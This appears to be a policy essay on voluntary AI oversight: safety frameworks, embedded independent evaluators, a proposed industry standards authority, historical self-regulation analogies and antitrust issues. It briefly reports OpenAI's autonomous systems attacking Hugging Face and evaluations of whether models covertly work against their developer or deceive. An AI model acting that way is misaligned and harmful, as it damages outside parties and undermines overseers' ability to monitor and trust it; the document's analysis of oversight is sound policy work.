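In more than five years, no rival platform has joined Meta's Oversight Board. Just Security still describes it as the only attempt at independent platform governance. The other platforms seem to have suffered very little for staying out. Meta created the board when it was in serious trouble, and a platform with fewer scandals had less to gain from one. The board also doesn't appear to have won Meta many users or advertisers, so rivals had no obvious reward for joining.

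Joining would also have been awkward for rivals. They would have had to obey a board that depended on Meta's money, and Meta had picked many of the board's first members. But that doesn't explain why no rival set up its own board. This case is fairly strong evidence that companies don't copy a working example just because one exists.

### Twelve frameworks, much less substance

Frontier safety frameworks spread much further. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI followed with its own framework that December, and by late 2025 twelve developers had one. Anthropic's example doesn't fully explain this spread. Stelling and colleagues link the frameworks to the AI Seoul Summit of May 2024, where developers promised governments that they would publish such documents. A summit meets both of the game's conditions, because each company can see the others promise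 and a company that declines is conspicuous.

The developers copied the practice of publishing such a document much more thoroughly than they copied its contents. Stelling and colleagues scored the companies on 65 criteria. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median of 18%. Cohere scored lowest, at 8%.

| Part of the framework | Best practice among the twelve | Median |
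|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 75% | 20% |
| Risk treatment | 54% | 21% |
| Risk identification | 47% | 16% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 39% | 17% |

The gap is widest in governance, which ought to be the easiest part to copy, since a company needs no new science to put an executive in charge of risk. Anthropic scored 75% for describing such a role, but eight of the twelve companies scored nothing for it, and the other three got 25%. Seven companies scored nothing on internal audit. Some may have had risk executives or internal auditors without mentioning them, but most competitors didn't describe the executive role even though they had a written example to follow.

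A rival that copied Anthropic's framework word for word would have scored only 34%. The standard may be too demanding for such a young field, but companies could have done considerably better, scoring 54%, with ideas their peers were already using.

Stelling and colleagues found that several developers have frameworks that measure risk relative to their competitors. If each developer may accept as much risk as the riskiest model already on the market poses, the least careful company sets the standard for all of them.

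Anthropic blamed competition when it removed its core commitment in February 2026. Its chief scientist said that unilateral commitments made no sense while competitors raced ahead, which is the position of the lone accepter in the game. Its main rivals all had frameworks by then, but under most frameworks a company only "may consider" steps such as pausing, so few rivals had accepted anything as demanding as Anthropic's original pledge. The spread of frameworks may have made the problem worse. Once every large developer had one, a casual observer couldn't tell which developers were holding out, so they lost little by doing so.

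The removal doesn't show whether the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt, because in either case a company would drop a promise that its rivals hadn't matched. The useful test would be whether a developer keeps an expensive promise after its rivals have matched it.

### The pledges of September 2026

On 12 September Anthropic promised to give independent evaluators ongoing, employee-like access to its systems, and OpenAI made the same promise within hours. No other commitment in this area has spread so fast. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was right but the details needed work. Neither remark committed a company to anything. In its letter on embedding evaluators, published on 18 September, the AI Evaluator Forum asked all frontier developers to make the same commitment. Transluce says more than 200 people have signed the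 letter.

OpenAI had its own reasons to act. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) notes that Altman's promise came after details emerged of how OpenAI's autonomous systems had attacked Hugging Face, another AI company. Even if Anthropic hadn't spoken first, OpenAI might well have offered some kind of outside review, but it's hard to believe it would have chosen the same terms on the same day.

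Anthropic delivered sooner. Thirty-three days after the pledge, it said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started to give employee-like access to a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, and was in early talks with several others, including Hugging Face.

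METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. Anthropic let outsiders reach and publish an uncomfortable conclusion, but readers can't check much of the evidence for it.

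OpenAI signed its agreements 65 days after its pledge. The terms below come from OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and Mowshowitz, who quotes several of the announcements.

| Evaluator | Assignment | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI's intentions, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
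| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging training by studying what happens inside a model | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some publication |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's internal tests capture deception, manipulation and similar behaviour | Six weeks on site |

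This access includes things outsiders rarely see, such as unreleased models and training records, but it is less than an employee gets. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four evaluators seemed free to talk to staff and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo can talk freely only to employees on an approved list, and it can't publish what they say unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

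By 4 December the complaints had become more specific. In EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said that OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". Transluce said its access was not comparable to an employee's either. Outsiders can make this comparison partly because Apollo insisted on the right to publicly explain the limits it worked under. A developer that wants its rivals' promises to be meaningful should ask for that right in every evaluator's contract, including those with its own evaluators.

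Mowshowitz noticed that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling the White House accord and didn't mention Altman's pledge. The accord asks companies to work with external auditors or evaluators, which is much easier than giving them employee-like access. If OpenAI now measures itself against the accord, a weak promise shared by six companies has partly replaced a strong one made by two. Anthropic also cites the accord in its October update, but alongside the September commitment.

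### Meta's refusal

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, rejected industry-wide coordination and reportedly advised President Trump against the standards authority that three rivals are planning. The usual sources of pressure are weaker at Meta. It earns most of its money from advertising, so it depends less on hospitals and banks that want a well-supervised model, and few of its employees signed the July letter. Meta employs many people outside AI, so the 62 signatures don't measure how worried its AI researchers are, but they put little pressure on the company.

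Zuckerberg did sign the White House accord in late September along with his competitors. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that he stressed the need for public confidence and said the companies had agreed to several layers of auditing and controls. Signing may have been easier because the president had asked everyone at once. The terms were also mild. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums them up as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

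An agreement that every company will sign can weaken the pressure on the most reluctant one. Before the accord, a journalist could describe Meta as the company that wouldn't coordinate, but afterwards Meta had signed the same document as Anthropic. In the game, it would have avoided the penalty of 2 for holding out, at much less than the cost of real oversight. The accord could still become more demanding, since the White House was considering making it binding.

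### Fifty older mechanisms

Rosenbacke and colleagues collected fifty older ways of letting someone say no or check a decision, from the football referee to the flight recorder. They found that almost every one began as a single rule that one party adopted without waiting for the others. They conclude that a laboratory should start alone, with something small.

But they counted only mechanisms that survived. They call the list illustrative and rank it by how well known each item is to a general reader, so a rule that one company tried and nobody copied would be unlikely to appear on it. Suppose parties acting alone start 1,000 mechanisms and 10% of them spread, while groups start 20 and half of those spread. Then 100 of the 110 surviving mechanisms, or about 91%, would have begun with one party, even though a joint start was five times as likely to succeed.

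Rosenbacke and colleagues do include failures such as Enron's auditor and the Boeing 737 MAX. But in those cases a widespread mechanism broke down, and a company deciding whether to go first needs to know about the mechanisms that never became widespread.

The "one party" was also often an authority that could impose its rule on others. Among the ten best-known items, the veto came from the Roman state, the recall of faulty cars from an American law, the right to a second medical opinion from a Swedish law, and the devil's advocate from the Catholic Church. None of these authorities risked losing customers to a competitor. The study is decent evidence that oversight can start small and grow, but it provides much less evidence about whether one company's voluntary step will lead its rivals to follow. The paper describes the old mechanisms as "principles, not proof".

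### When others follow, and what it costs if they don't

A competitor is most likely to follow when doing so is inexpensive and it already has a reason to want something similar. OpenAI was in that position in September. A pledge required no immediate spending, and the company was under criticism for its own security breach. Other platforms had no comparable reason to join Meta's Oversight Board.

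Getting rivals to copy the substance of the commitment requires more. The commitment has to be specific enough for an outsider to notice when a copy falls short. "Employee-like access" is reasonably specific, because most employees can read Slack, but "may consider pausing" is too vague. Somebody independent has to be free to report the shortfall, and the people the rival depends on have to care about it. It also helps if a rival can meet the same standard without submitting to a body created by the first company.

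Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a way to reduce the risk of going first. A developer would begin by publishing who can stop its decisions and how long it takes to build and check each model. Publishing this gives rivals little useful information and doesn't itself slow the developer down. More demanding promises, such as letting an outsider halt a training run, would take effect only once a set number of developers had signed.

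In the two-developer game, a conditional promise removes the payoff of 0. A developer that signs gets 5 if its rival also signs and 2 if it doesn't, while one that refuses gets 2 either way, so signing can't make it worse off, even without outside pressure. The developers would still need verification afterwards, since secretly breaking the agreement would earn 6. The promise also doesn't protect the public until enough companies sign, and a cynical company could sign because it expects that never to happen. Requiring only some of the industry to sign would stop a single holdout such as Meta from blocking the agreement, but the companies that signed would then have to accept some competition from those that hadn't.

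Anthropic has unilaterally slowed some of its work on new models. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company postponed the first stage of training its next frontier model, originally planned for November, by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. It also moved more than 100 technical employees from advancing its models to projects such as alignment. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new model to help improve future ones, according to *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026).

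The delay doesn't affect the models Anthropic already sells, but it could be expensive. If the new model would have raised the company's quarterly revenue of $16.8 billion by 10%, and the full six-week delay carried through to its release, Anthropic would lose nearly $800 million in revenue. It could lose much more if customers switched to a rival during the delay and stayed.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) gives competitors a reason to doubt the first mover's motives. When Amodei called for a slowdown, Anthropic was ahead of its competitors, had just had two profitable quarters in a row and was preparing to go public. A general slowdown would help preserve its lead. This is a good objection to Anthropic's request that everyone slow down, but it applies less to a delay that Anthropic imposes only on itself, since that gives up some of the lead. Even so, a six-week delay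 is easier for a company in front than for one that is behind.

Letting evaluators in also exposes a company to criticism that its competitors can avoid. NPR reports that METR's findings prompted calls for new regulation and concern about how close the top companies were to AI that builds its own successors. Those findings were about Anthropic because Anthropic had let METR in. A developer that kept evaluators out might be moving just as fast, but there would be no such report about it. Unless journalists and regulators treat a missing report as a bad sign, they end up punishing the company that was first to let evaluators in.

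Amodei doesn't seem to expect imitation to be enough, since *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) sets out principles for legislation before listing what Anthropic is doing voluntarily. By early December OpenAI had responded by proposing limits tied to human capabilities. This is a further sign of interest in a joint slowdown, but a company gives up much less by making a proposal than by delaying a model.

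## From a single company's scheme to an industry body

An overseer shared by several developers avoids some of the problems of a single company's scheme. If every developer waits 30 days for a review, none gains a month on the others. Sharing also saves money, since three developers could split the cost of a $30 million laboratory that tests for biological risks instead of each building one. Common standards make results easier to compare and reuse. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* describes Appia, an effort to turn international standards into practical criteria that outside assessors can apply to different companies' models and applications.

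A shared body could also stop a developer from shopping around for a lenient overseer, but only if it assigns the reviewers, since many of Gujarat's auditors reported what the plants wanted even though they were certified. If the companies capture the shared body, however, there may be no other overseer to contradict it.

### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

The current American plan dates from July 2026, when Hassabis proposed a standards body with federal oversight in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. The body would set benchmark scores above which a model counts as "frontier-class", wherever it comes from and whether or not its weights are published. Developers would share these models with the body up to 30 days before release. It would work with federal agencies and national laboratories to test them for dangerous skills in areas such as hacking and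 biology, and for signs of deception. Sharing would be voluntary at first, but once the tests proved reliable, frontier models would have to pass them before release in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading labs if the situation became serious enough.

Hassabis wanted most of the money to come from industry, because good engineers and large-scale testing are expensive. Peers reports in *Hassabis' AI Standards Idea Gets Support* that rivals including Altman and Microsoft's Satya Nadella welcomed the idea. Amodei preferred a stricter plan, which Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compares to the Federal Aviation Administration because it would, from the start, give a federal agency the power to block a release.

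For a while the White House seemed likely to act. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, cites a Bloomberg report that the White House was reviewing a similar proposal, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop. Hassabis told Axios he hoped the body would be working before the end of the year (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026). But Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang publicly opposed the plan, and 李 reports that a draft executive order then stalled. The White House told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government got further involved.

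Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were already discussing a standards body when Amodei called for a slowdown in September, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. OpenAI confirmed the work on 15 September. By 24 September the plan had a tentative name, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, and no longer included government oversight.

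The authority would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting safety and security incidents, and certify auditors. It would also specify how labs should keep promises they have already made. The working group hasn't settled whether the authority should test models itself. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already does some of this, but some members of the group doubt it has the resources to keep up.

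李 names several people the group has considered as chief executive, chair or scientific adviser, some of whom it had not yet approached:

- Sriram Krishnan, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration
- Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under President Biden
- Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state
- David Friedberg, an entrepreneur and investor
- Beth Barnes, head of the evaluator METR, as a scientific adviser
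- Paul Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, also as a scientific adviser

The two possible scientific advisers know the subject extremely well but have obvious conflicts of interest. Barnes would advise a body that might certify METR and its competitors, while Christiano helps to govern one of the companies the body would oversee. They could recuse themselves from decisions that affect those organisations, but that would leave them little to advise on.

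The first round of assessments is expected to exclude Meta and many developers of open models, whose weights anyone can download. The authority could cover them later if their models become capable enough. The Frontier Model Forum, founded by Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, already has similar aims. A person who worked with the forum told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about risk by creating a new organisation, which may not solve the problem. The authority will have to do something the forum doesn't, and certifying auditors is probably the best candidate.

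The founders hoped to launch the authority by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, and in mid-October Austin said they were still building it. The companies that signed the White House accord are due to hire auditors by 31 December, so the first auditors may well start before anyone can certify them. The authority would then find it awkward to refuse to certify a firm that its own funders were already using.

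### Why brokers obey FINRA

The three developers took FINRA, which regulates American brokers, as their model. FINRA writes and enforces rules, watches trading for manipulation, licenses brokers and resolves disputes (Constellation Research, *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?*, 2026). Its members fund this work through fees.

A firm that sells securities to the American public generally has to join FINRA, so it can't escape a ruling by resigning unless it also gives up that business. FINRA can fine a member, suspend it or bar it from the industry. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) approves most of FINRA's rules, hears appeals against its penalties, and can discipline FINRA itself.

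SEC supervision protects the public from lenient enforcement by FINRA and brokers from unfair treatment. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling a broker before the SEC had reviewed the case. A private AI body with the power to ban a model would probably face similar legal challenges unless a public agency could review its decisions.

| Feature | FINRA | Hassabis's proposal | The planned authority |
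|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | Compulsory for most brokers | Voluntary review, later a condition of release in the US | Undecided |
| Penalties | Fines, suspensions and bans | No US release for a model that fails, once review is compulsory | Not set out |
| Government supervisor | SEC | Federal oversight | None |
| Money | Mostly members' fees | Mostly industry | The developers |
| Board | Public members outnumber industry | Includes independent experts and open-source representatives | Undecided |

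The authority would therefore lack a supervisor, and it has no announced way to compel or punish anyone. Stan (2026) confirms in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that its enforcement powers have not been decided. The founders could create some by contract. For example, each company could deposit money that it would lose if it released a model without a review. But a company could still decline to sign, or leave when the contract ended.

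Despite its powers, FINRA can miss even an enormous fraud. Its examiners repeatedly looked at Bernard Madoff's brokerage without discovering his, and the SEC missed it too.

AI evaluators also have a harder job than FINRA's examiners, because they have no settled way to measure what they are looking for. Elham Tabassi, a former chief AI adviser at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, explains this in a podcast, *How to Design a Better AI Regulator* (Klonick, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026). When the United States set up its drug regulator, she says, randomised trials were more or less settled, whereas an AI body must "build the ruler and use it" at the same time. (Randomised drug trials actually became standard decades after the regulator's creation, so medicine also had to build some of its ruler along the way.)

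Tabassi's other warning is more worrying for a body that controls releases. Once a developer needs to pass a test, it has a reason to train its model for that test, which can cost much less than making the model safe. It can also run published tests privately and submit the model only when it knows the model will pass. The public may then assume that the model is safe because it passed. Hassabis wants the body to develop secret tests, which would help. Nguyen and colleagues want the body to certify a developer's processes and continuous monitoring, since a certificate for one model on one day soon goes out of date.

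### Nuclear operators and chemical makers

American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. Its inspection teams include engineers from other companies' plants. INPO grades each plant and shares the grades with the industry's chief executives, so the head of a badly run plant has to face peers who know its grade. The reports are confidential, which encourages staff to be frank but prevents the public from checking them.

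Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the best-known study of INPO, takes its title from the operators' shared exposure, since an accident at one plant could turn the public and the government against all of them. Under federal law, every operator could also have to pay compensation after a serious accident at any reactor, up to $5 million per reactor in 1979 and $63 million from 1988.

Peer pressure had limits, though. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without getting its managers to fix the problems. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. The shutdown gave INPO's criticism much more force. INPO then complained directly to the company's board, and the company's leadership soon changed.

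Emergency shutdowns became much less common at American reactors during the 1980s. It's hard to say how much credit INPO deserves, because the regulator tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island and every operator had joined INPO, leaving no non-members for comparison.

The American chemical industry's trade association adopted a programme called Responsible Care in the late 1980s, after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Members promised to follow codes on pollution and safety, but the association had no serious penalty for those that didn't. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, used government data on toxic emissions to compare members with other chemical companies between 1987 and 1996. After adjusting for each plant's size and line of business, they found that members improved more slowly than non-members.

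Companies chose whether to join, and dirtier ones were more likely to, so the study can't prove that membership itself slowed anyone's progress. *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) compared similar plants to address this problem. It estimated that participation raised a plant's pollution, weighted by toxicity, by about 16% relative to similar plants outside the programme. One plausible explanation is that weak members benefited from the programme's reputation without doing what it required. The result gives no sign that joining a scheme without penalties made companies cleaner.

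AI developers share some of the nuclear operators' exposure. The attack by OpenAI's systems on Hugging Face increased pressure for industry-wide standards, and a catastrophe would probably bring severe restrictions on every lab. But AI developers have no common liability fund, and no regulator can shut them down as the nuclear commission shut Peach Bottom. Nuclear operators in the 1980s were also mostly local monopolies, so they could help each other run reactors better without losing customers, whereas AI developers compete for the same customers. As currently planned, the authority looks more like Responsible Care than INPO.

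### When a safety agreement may be illegal

An antitrust lawyer could see an agreement among competing AI developers to slow down as an agreement to limit output. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually weigh the benefits of a shared technical standard against its harms, but they are much more hostile to agreements that limit output.

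A safety motive doesn't remove an industry body's antitrust risk. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a society of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that cheap engineering would be unsafe. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because antitrust law is based on the premise that competition is good, and exceptions are up to Congress.

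On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's call, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They allege that the companies' leaders formed an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Public agreement doesn't prove that the executives made a deal, so the subscribers will need more than those remarks. A standards body with written rules for a joint slowdown would give future plaintiffs much better evidence of an agreement.

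Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman said safety work needn't wait for one. Each position makes sense for different activities. Sharing tests and incident reports carries fairly little legal risk if the companies don't discuss prices or release plans, but coordinating a slowdown, which Hassabis's proposal would allow, carries much more.

The SEC's supervision of FINRA also helps with the antitrust problem. In *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975), the Supreme Court held that antitrust law didn't apply to stock exchanges' fixed commissions, because the SEC had the power to oversee them. An AI body without a supervisor would not have this protection.

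The voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the companies signed at the White House on 29 September, seems to offer a substitute. It endorses regular meetings where the companies agree on ways to make their AI safer. Austin thinks this looks like a soft antitrust waiver but could equally work as a threat. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal antitrust enforcers, attended the signing. The next morning he revealed that the FTC was investigating several of the signatories over possible harm to consumers. Days later, Trump appointed him to the task force that manages the government's relations with the companies. On Austin's reading, the administration can punish the companies for a slowdown it dislikes while still tolerating coordination it favors.

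That is an uncomfortable basis for a safety body, since the developers might be most afraid to act together when a slowdown was most needed. The accord also can't stop private lawsuits, and customers who win an antitrust case can collect three times their losses, whatever the White House said about the meetings.

In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust specialists about a formal exemption from antitrust law. Most of those who answered opposed one but welcomed guidance from regulators. The Justice Department already has a suitable procedure, which lets companies describe a plan and ask whether the department intends to challenge it. The department's answer wouldn't bind private plaintiffs, but it would probably be enough for joint testing. For a binding slowdown, the companies would be much safer with a law.

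### Incumbents, open models and the public

Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. In a blog post quoted by The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026), he accepted that AI needs guardrails but asked who would write them and whose interests they would protect. The question is a good one, even though Cohere has its own interest here, since its safety framework scored lowest of the twelve that Stelling and colleagues graded.

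Incumbents have abused standard-setting before. In the early 1980s an American fire safety association was about to approve plastic pipes for electrical wiring, which competed with steel ones. Steel interests recruited 230 people to join the association and vote no, and the proposal failed by 394 votes to 390. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court held that the steel company behind the campaign was not immune from antitrust liability.

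An AI body could disadvantage newcomers even if no company packed its meetings with supporters. If a review cost $5 million, Anthropic would take in that much revenue in about 40 minutes at its recent rate, while a start-up with revenue of $50 million a year would need more than a month. Fees that rise with revenue would remove most of this disadvantage.

Open models present a harder problem. Hassabis wants labs to work with the body on critical weaknesses they discover after release, but a developer can't repair copies that people have already downloaded. Users can also remove an open model's safeguards. A test that accounted for this would fail more open models than closed ones, partly because releasing an open model is riskier. Open-model developers would have better grounds for complaint if the body ignored the benefits of openness, such as letting independent researchers study a model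 without asking permission.

To answer the charge that an industry body would favor incumbents, Hassabis proposes exempting models below the frontier and giving open-source representatives a place on the board. The authority's burden would also fall mainly on its founders at first, since Meta and most open developers could release models without a review. But the authority would set the benchmarks that decide who needs a review. Its founders could later move the threshold to include a promising competitor, and the authority hasn't yet promised the open-source board seats that might prevent this.

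Nguyen and colleagues would let AI companies pay for shared testing equipment, but only neutral money would fund the people who define "safe" and "tested". Institutions with a record of serving the public interest, such as the research organisation RAND and the Center for Democracy & Technology, would do the evaluations. The companies would have to commit money and access to their models together for several years, so that they couldn't quietly withdraw either. This seems a stronger protection than board seats alone. The neutral money would still have to be found, but foundations or governments could plausibly afford it because writing standards costs far less than running large tests.

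Austin complains more broadly that executives and officials are settling these matters in private meetings, without the public. FINRA addresses this by having more public members than industry members on its board, though Nguyen and colleagues warn that the public members can acquire conflicts of interest over time. The three would reserve seats for public interest groups and allied governments. Kat Duffy, one of the three, adds in the podcast that America's allies are unlikely to trust a body that reflects only the wishes of the US government and leading American companies.

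Hassabis would reply that the body's work is technical, and he leaves wider questions about values and the economy to society. But setting a test's pass mark is partly a judgement about acceptable risk. The authority could therefore leave test design to specialists and give members of the public a vote on the pass marks. Its reported candidates so far include former officials from both parties, but nobody from a consumer group or a trade union.

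## Whether voluntary oversight leads to law or delays it

An industry body can't do much about a developer that refuses to join, while a law applies to the developers it covers whether or not they agree to it. The value of a company-funded scheme therefore depends partly on whether it makes a law more or less likely.

Voluntary oversight could lead to law or delay it. It gives legislators rules that somebody has already tried, and it trains people who can later do the same work for the state. Other companies also have a harder time calling a rule impossible, and a company that already follows the rule will often want the law to impose it on rivals too. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Khan (2026) closely examines OpenAI's proposal for a federal law and judges that its transparency rules are the part Congress could put into practice soonest, because the big labs have already published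 safety frameworks and reports that Congress could use as templates.

A voluntary scheme can also delay a law by persuading the public that somebody is dealing with the problem and by giving politicians a reason to wait. The White House gave itself a reason to wait in 2026 when it told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government got further involved.

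Voluntary oversight can lead to one law while delaying another. If companies already do something modest, a law requiring it becomes easier to pass, but there is less demand for a law that goes further. Much of the evidence fits this pattern.

### How much restraint it takes to stop a law

Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, built an economic model of how companies can pre-empt a law by acting voluntarily. Companies first choose how far to restrain themselves. The public then decides whether to spend time and money campaigning for a law. If it campaigns, both sides lobby and the government sets a standard. Companies can foresee this, so they may restrain themselves just enough that a campaign is not worthwhile for the public.

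Suppose, for example, that rules can have up to ten steps of strictness, each worth 10 to the public and costing the companies 4. A campaign would cost the public 20, cost the companies 5 to oppose, and produce a law eight steps strict, leaving the public with 80 − 20 = 60. If the companies voluntarily take six steps, the public gets 60 without a campaign and has no reason to start one. The voluntary steps cost the companies 24, compared with 37 for opposing the campaign and then following the law.

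| Outcome | Public | Companies | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A law with eight steps | 60 | −37 | 23 |
| Six voluntary steps, which the companies keep to | 60 | −24 | 36 |
| Six promised steps, of which the companies take two | 20 | −8 | 12 |

In the second row, the public does as well as it would under the law, and the companies save money. Maxwell and colleagues derive conditions under which self-regulation leaves everyone at least as well off, counting the savings on lobbying. So a company that regulates itself only to stop a law may still be doing something useful.

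Companies restrain themselves more when the threat of a law is stronger. If a campaign cost the public 60, the law would be worth only 20 to it after costs, and two voluntary steps would be enough. If a campaign cost more than 80, the companies could safely do nothing. Maxwell and colleagues found some support for this in data on toxic chemicals. Companies cut their releases more when the threat of regulation grew, which the researchers measured by growth in conservation group membership. Places where such groups grow may differ in other ways, so this isn't proof, but it suggests that people who want good voluntary schemes should keep pushing for laws.

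Society can lose in at least two ways that matter for AI. First, the public may believe the companies are taking six steps when they are taking two, as in the last row. Second, companies may go back on the steps they took. Pollution equipment stays in place once a company has paid for it, but a developer can rewrite a safety policy in an afternoon, and outsiders may not notice if it stops following one. By the time they do, the campaign may have broken up, and starting another would take the public as much money and effort as the first.

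The other problem is harm to people who have no part in the campaign, such as those in other countries. Suppose each step is worth another 10 to them, so that the law is worth 80 and the voluntary scheme 60. The total is then 103 under the law and 96 under the scheme, even though the companies keep every promise. A catastrophe caused by AI would hurt many people who can't vote in American elections, so companies could satisfy American voters and still do too little.

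*Private Politics and Public Regulation* models self-regulation, boycotts and public regulation over time, and concludes that the option of self-regulation saves administrative costs but causes delays. A two-year delay would probably matter more in AI than in most industries, because the models a law was meant to cover could be much more capable by the time it passed.

### Experiments on voters, activists and officials

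The economic model assumes that people weigh up a voluntary scheme and demand less law if the scheme is good enough. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) tested this assumption in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* They ran experiments on how companies' voluntary environmental programmes affected demand for regulation among three groups that press for environmental rules: voters, government officials, and activists reached with help from the conservation group Audubon.

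Relatively modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek much stricter government rules. The result for activists is the most surprising, since they presumably know that companies use such programmes to avoid regulation. The result for officials may matter most, because they can act on their views directly. However, these findings come from surveys about the environment, and an activist who seems satisfied in a survey may still campaign when a real bill comes up.

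Malhotra and colleagues saw the strongest effects when every company in an industry joined. This is a problem for anyone who hopes one developer's scheme will spread. While only one developer accepts oversight, the public can see that its rivals don't, and the case for a law remains obvious. Once all of them accept modest oversight, demand for a law is likely to fall. By this reasoning, the White House accord, which six large companies signed, threatens legislation more than Anthropic's decision to let METR in.

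Other experiments suggest the opposite. *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* (2019) reports two studies of practices such as sustainable forestry and cage-free eggs. Announcements that companies had adopted these practices could increase public support for a law on the subject, although the effect depended on people's politics. One explanation is that the announcements show people there is a problem that needs regulating.

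The two sets of results can be reconciled. The studies on eggs and forestry covered laws that would require the practice the companies had adopted, while the environmental experiments covered rules much stricter than the companies' own. A company's endorsement may well help a law that copies its practice but hurt one that demands more. To avoid hurting stricter laws, a developer could say, when it announces a scheme, which parts of the problem the scheme doesn't solve.

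People don't seem to start out satisfied with private oversight of AI. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a survey experiment in which people in seven countries chose between combinations of rules. On average they preferred government to private authority, and safety to innovation, whether the AI was for workplaces, policing or war. Brazilians slightly preferred self-regulation by technology companies, and people in India and South Africa had no clear preference. The survey didn't test whether a new voluntary scheme would change anyone's mind, so support for regulation could still weaken if a well-publicised scheme appeared to work.

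### Safety frameworks in American state law

Frontier safety frameworks are the clearest case of a voluntary AI practice that became a legal duty. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it. Legislators wrote in the law's findings that major developers had already adopted frameworks voluntarily, but that not all were reporting consistently or fully enough.

The frameworks probably didn't cause the law. California's legislature had already passed a tougher bill, SB 1047, in 2024, and its sponsor had introduced it when only a few developers had a framework. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, partly because it singled out the largest models whether or not anyone used them in risky settings. SB 53 passed a year later and mainly requires disclosure. The existing frameworks gave legislators a practice to write into SB 53, and they may have made the bill easier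 to sign, since no large developer could call its main requirement impossible.

Amodei argues that it made sense for legislators to require disclosure first and write rules later for the dangers that turned out to be real, instead of guessing at the risks in 2023 or 2024. By June 2026 he thought it was time to write those rules. But his main example of the new evidence is Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with alarming hacking abilities, and he doesn't mention anything regulators learned from reports under the state laws. Disclosure may yet work as he hoped, but politicians seem to have responded faster to a dramatic new model than to the required reports.

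SB 53 also turned the practice of having a framework into a legal requirement, but it didn't specify what a framework must promise. The law was already in force when Anthropic dropped most of its pledge to pause in February 2026. It requires a developer that makes a material change to its framework to publish the new version and the reasons for the change, but not to keep the old promise. This improves on a purely voluntary framework, which a company could abandon silently, but the company still decides the level of safety.

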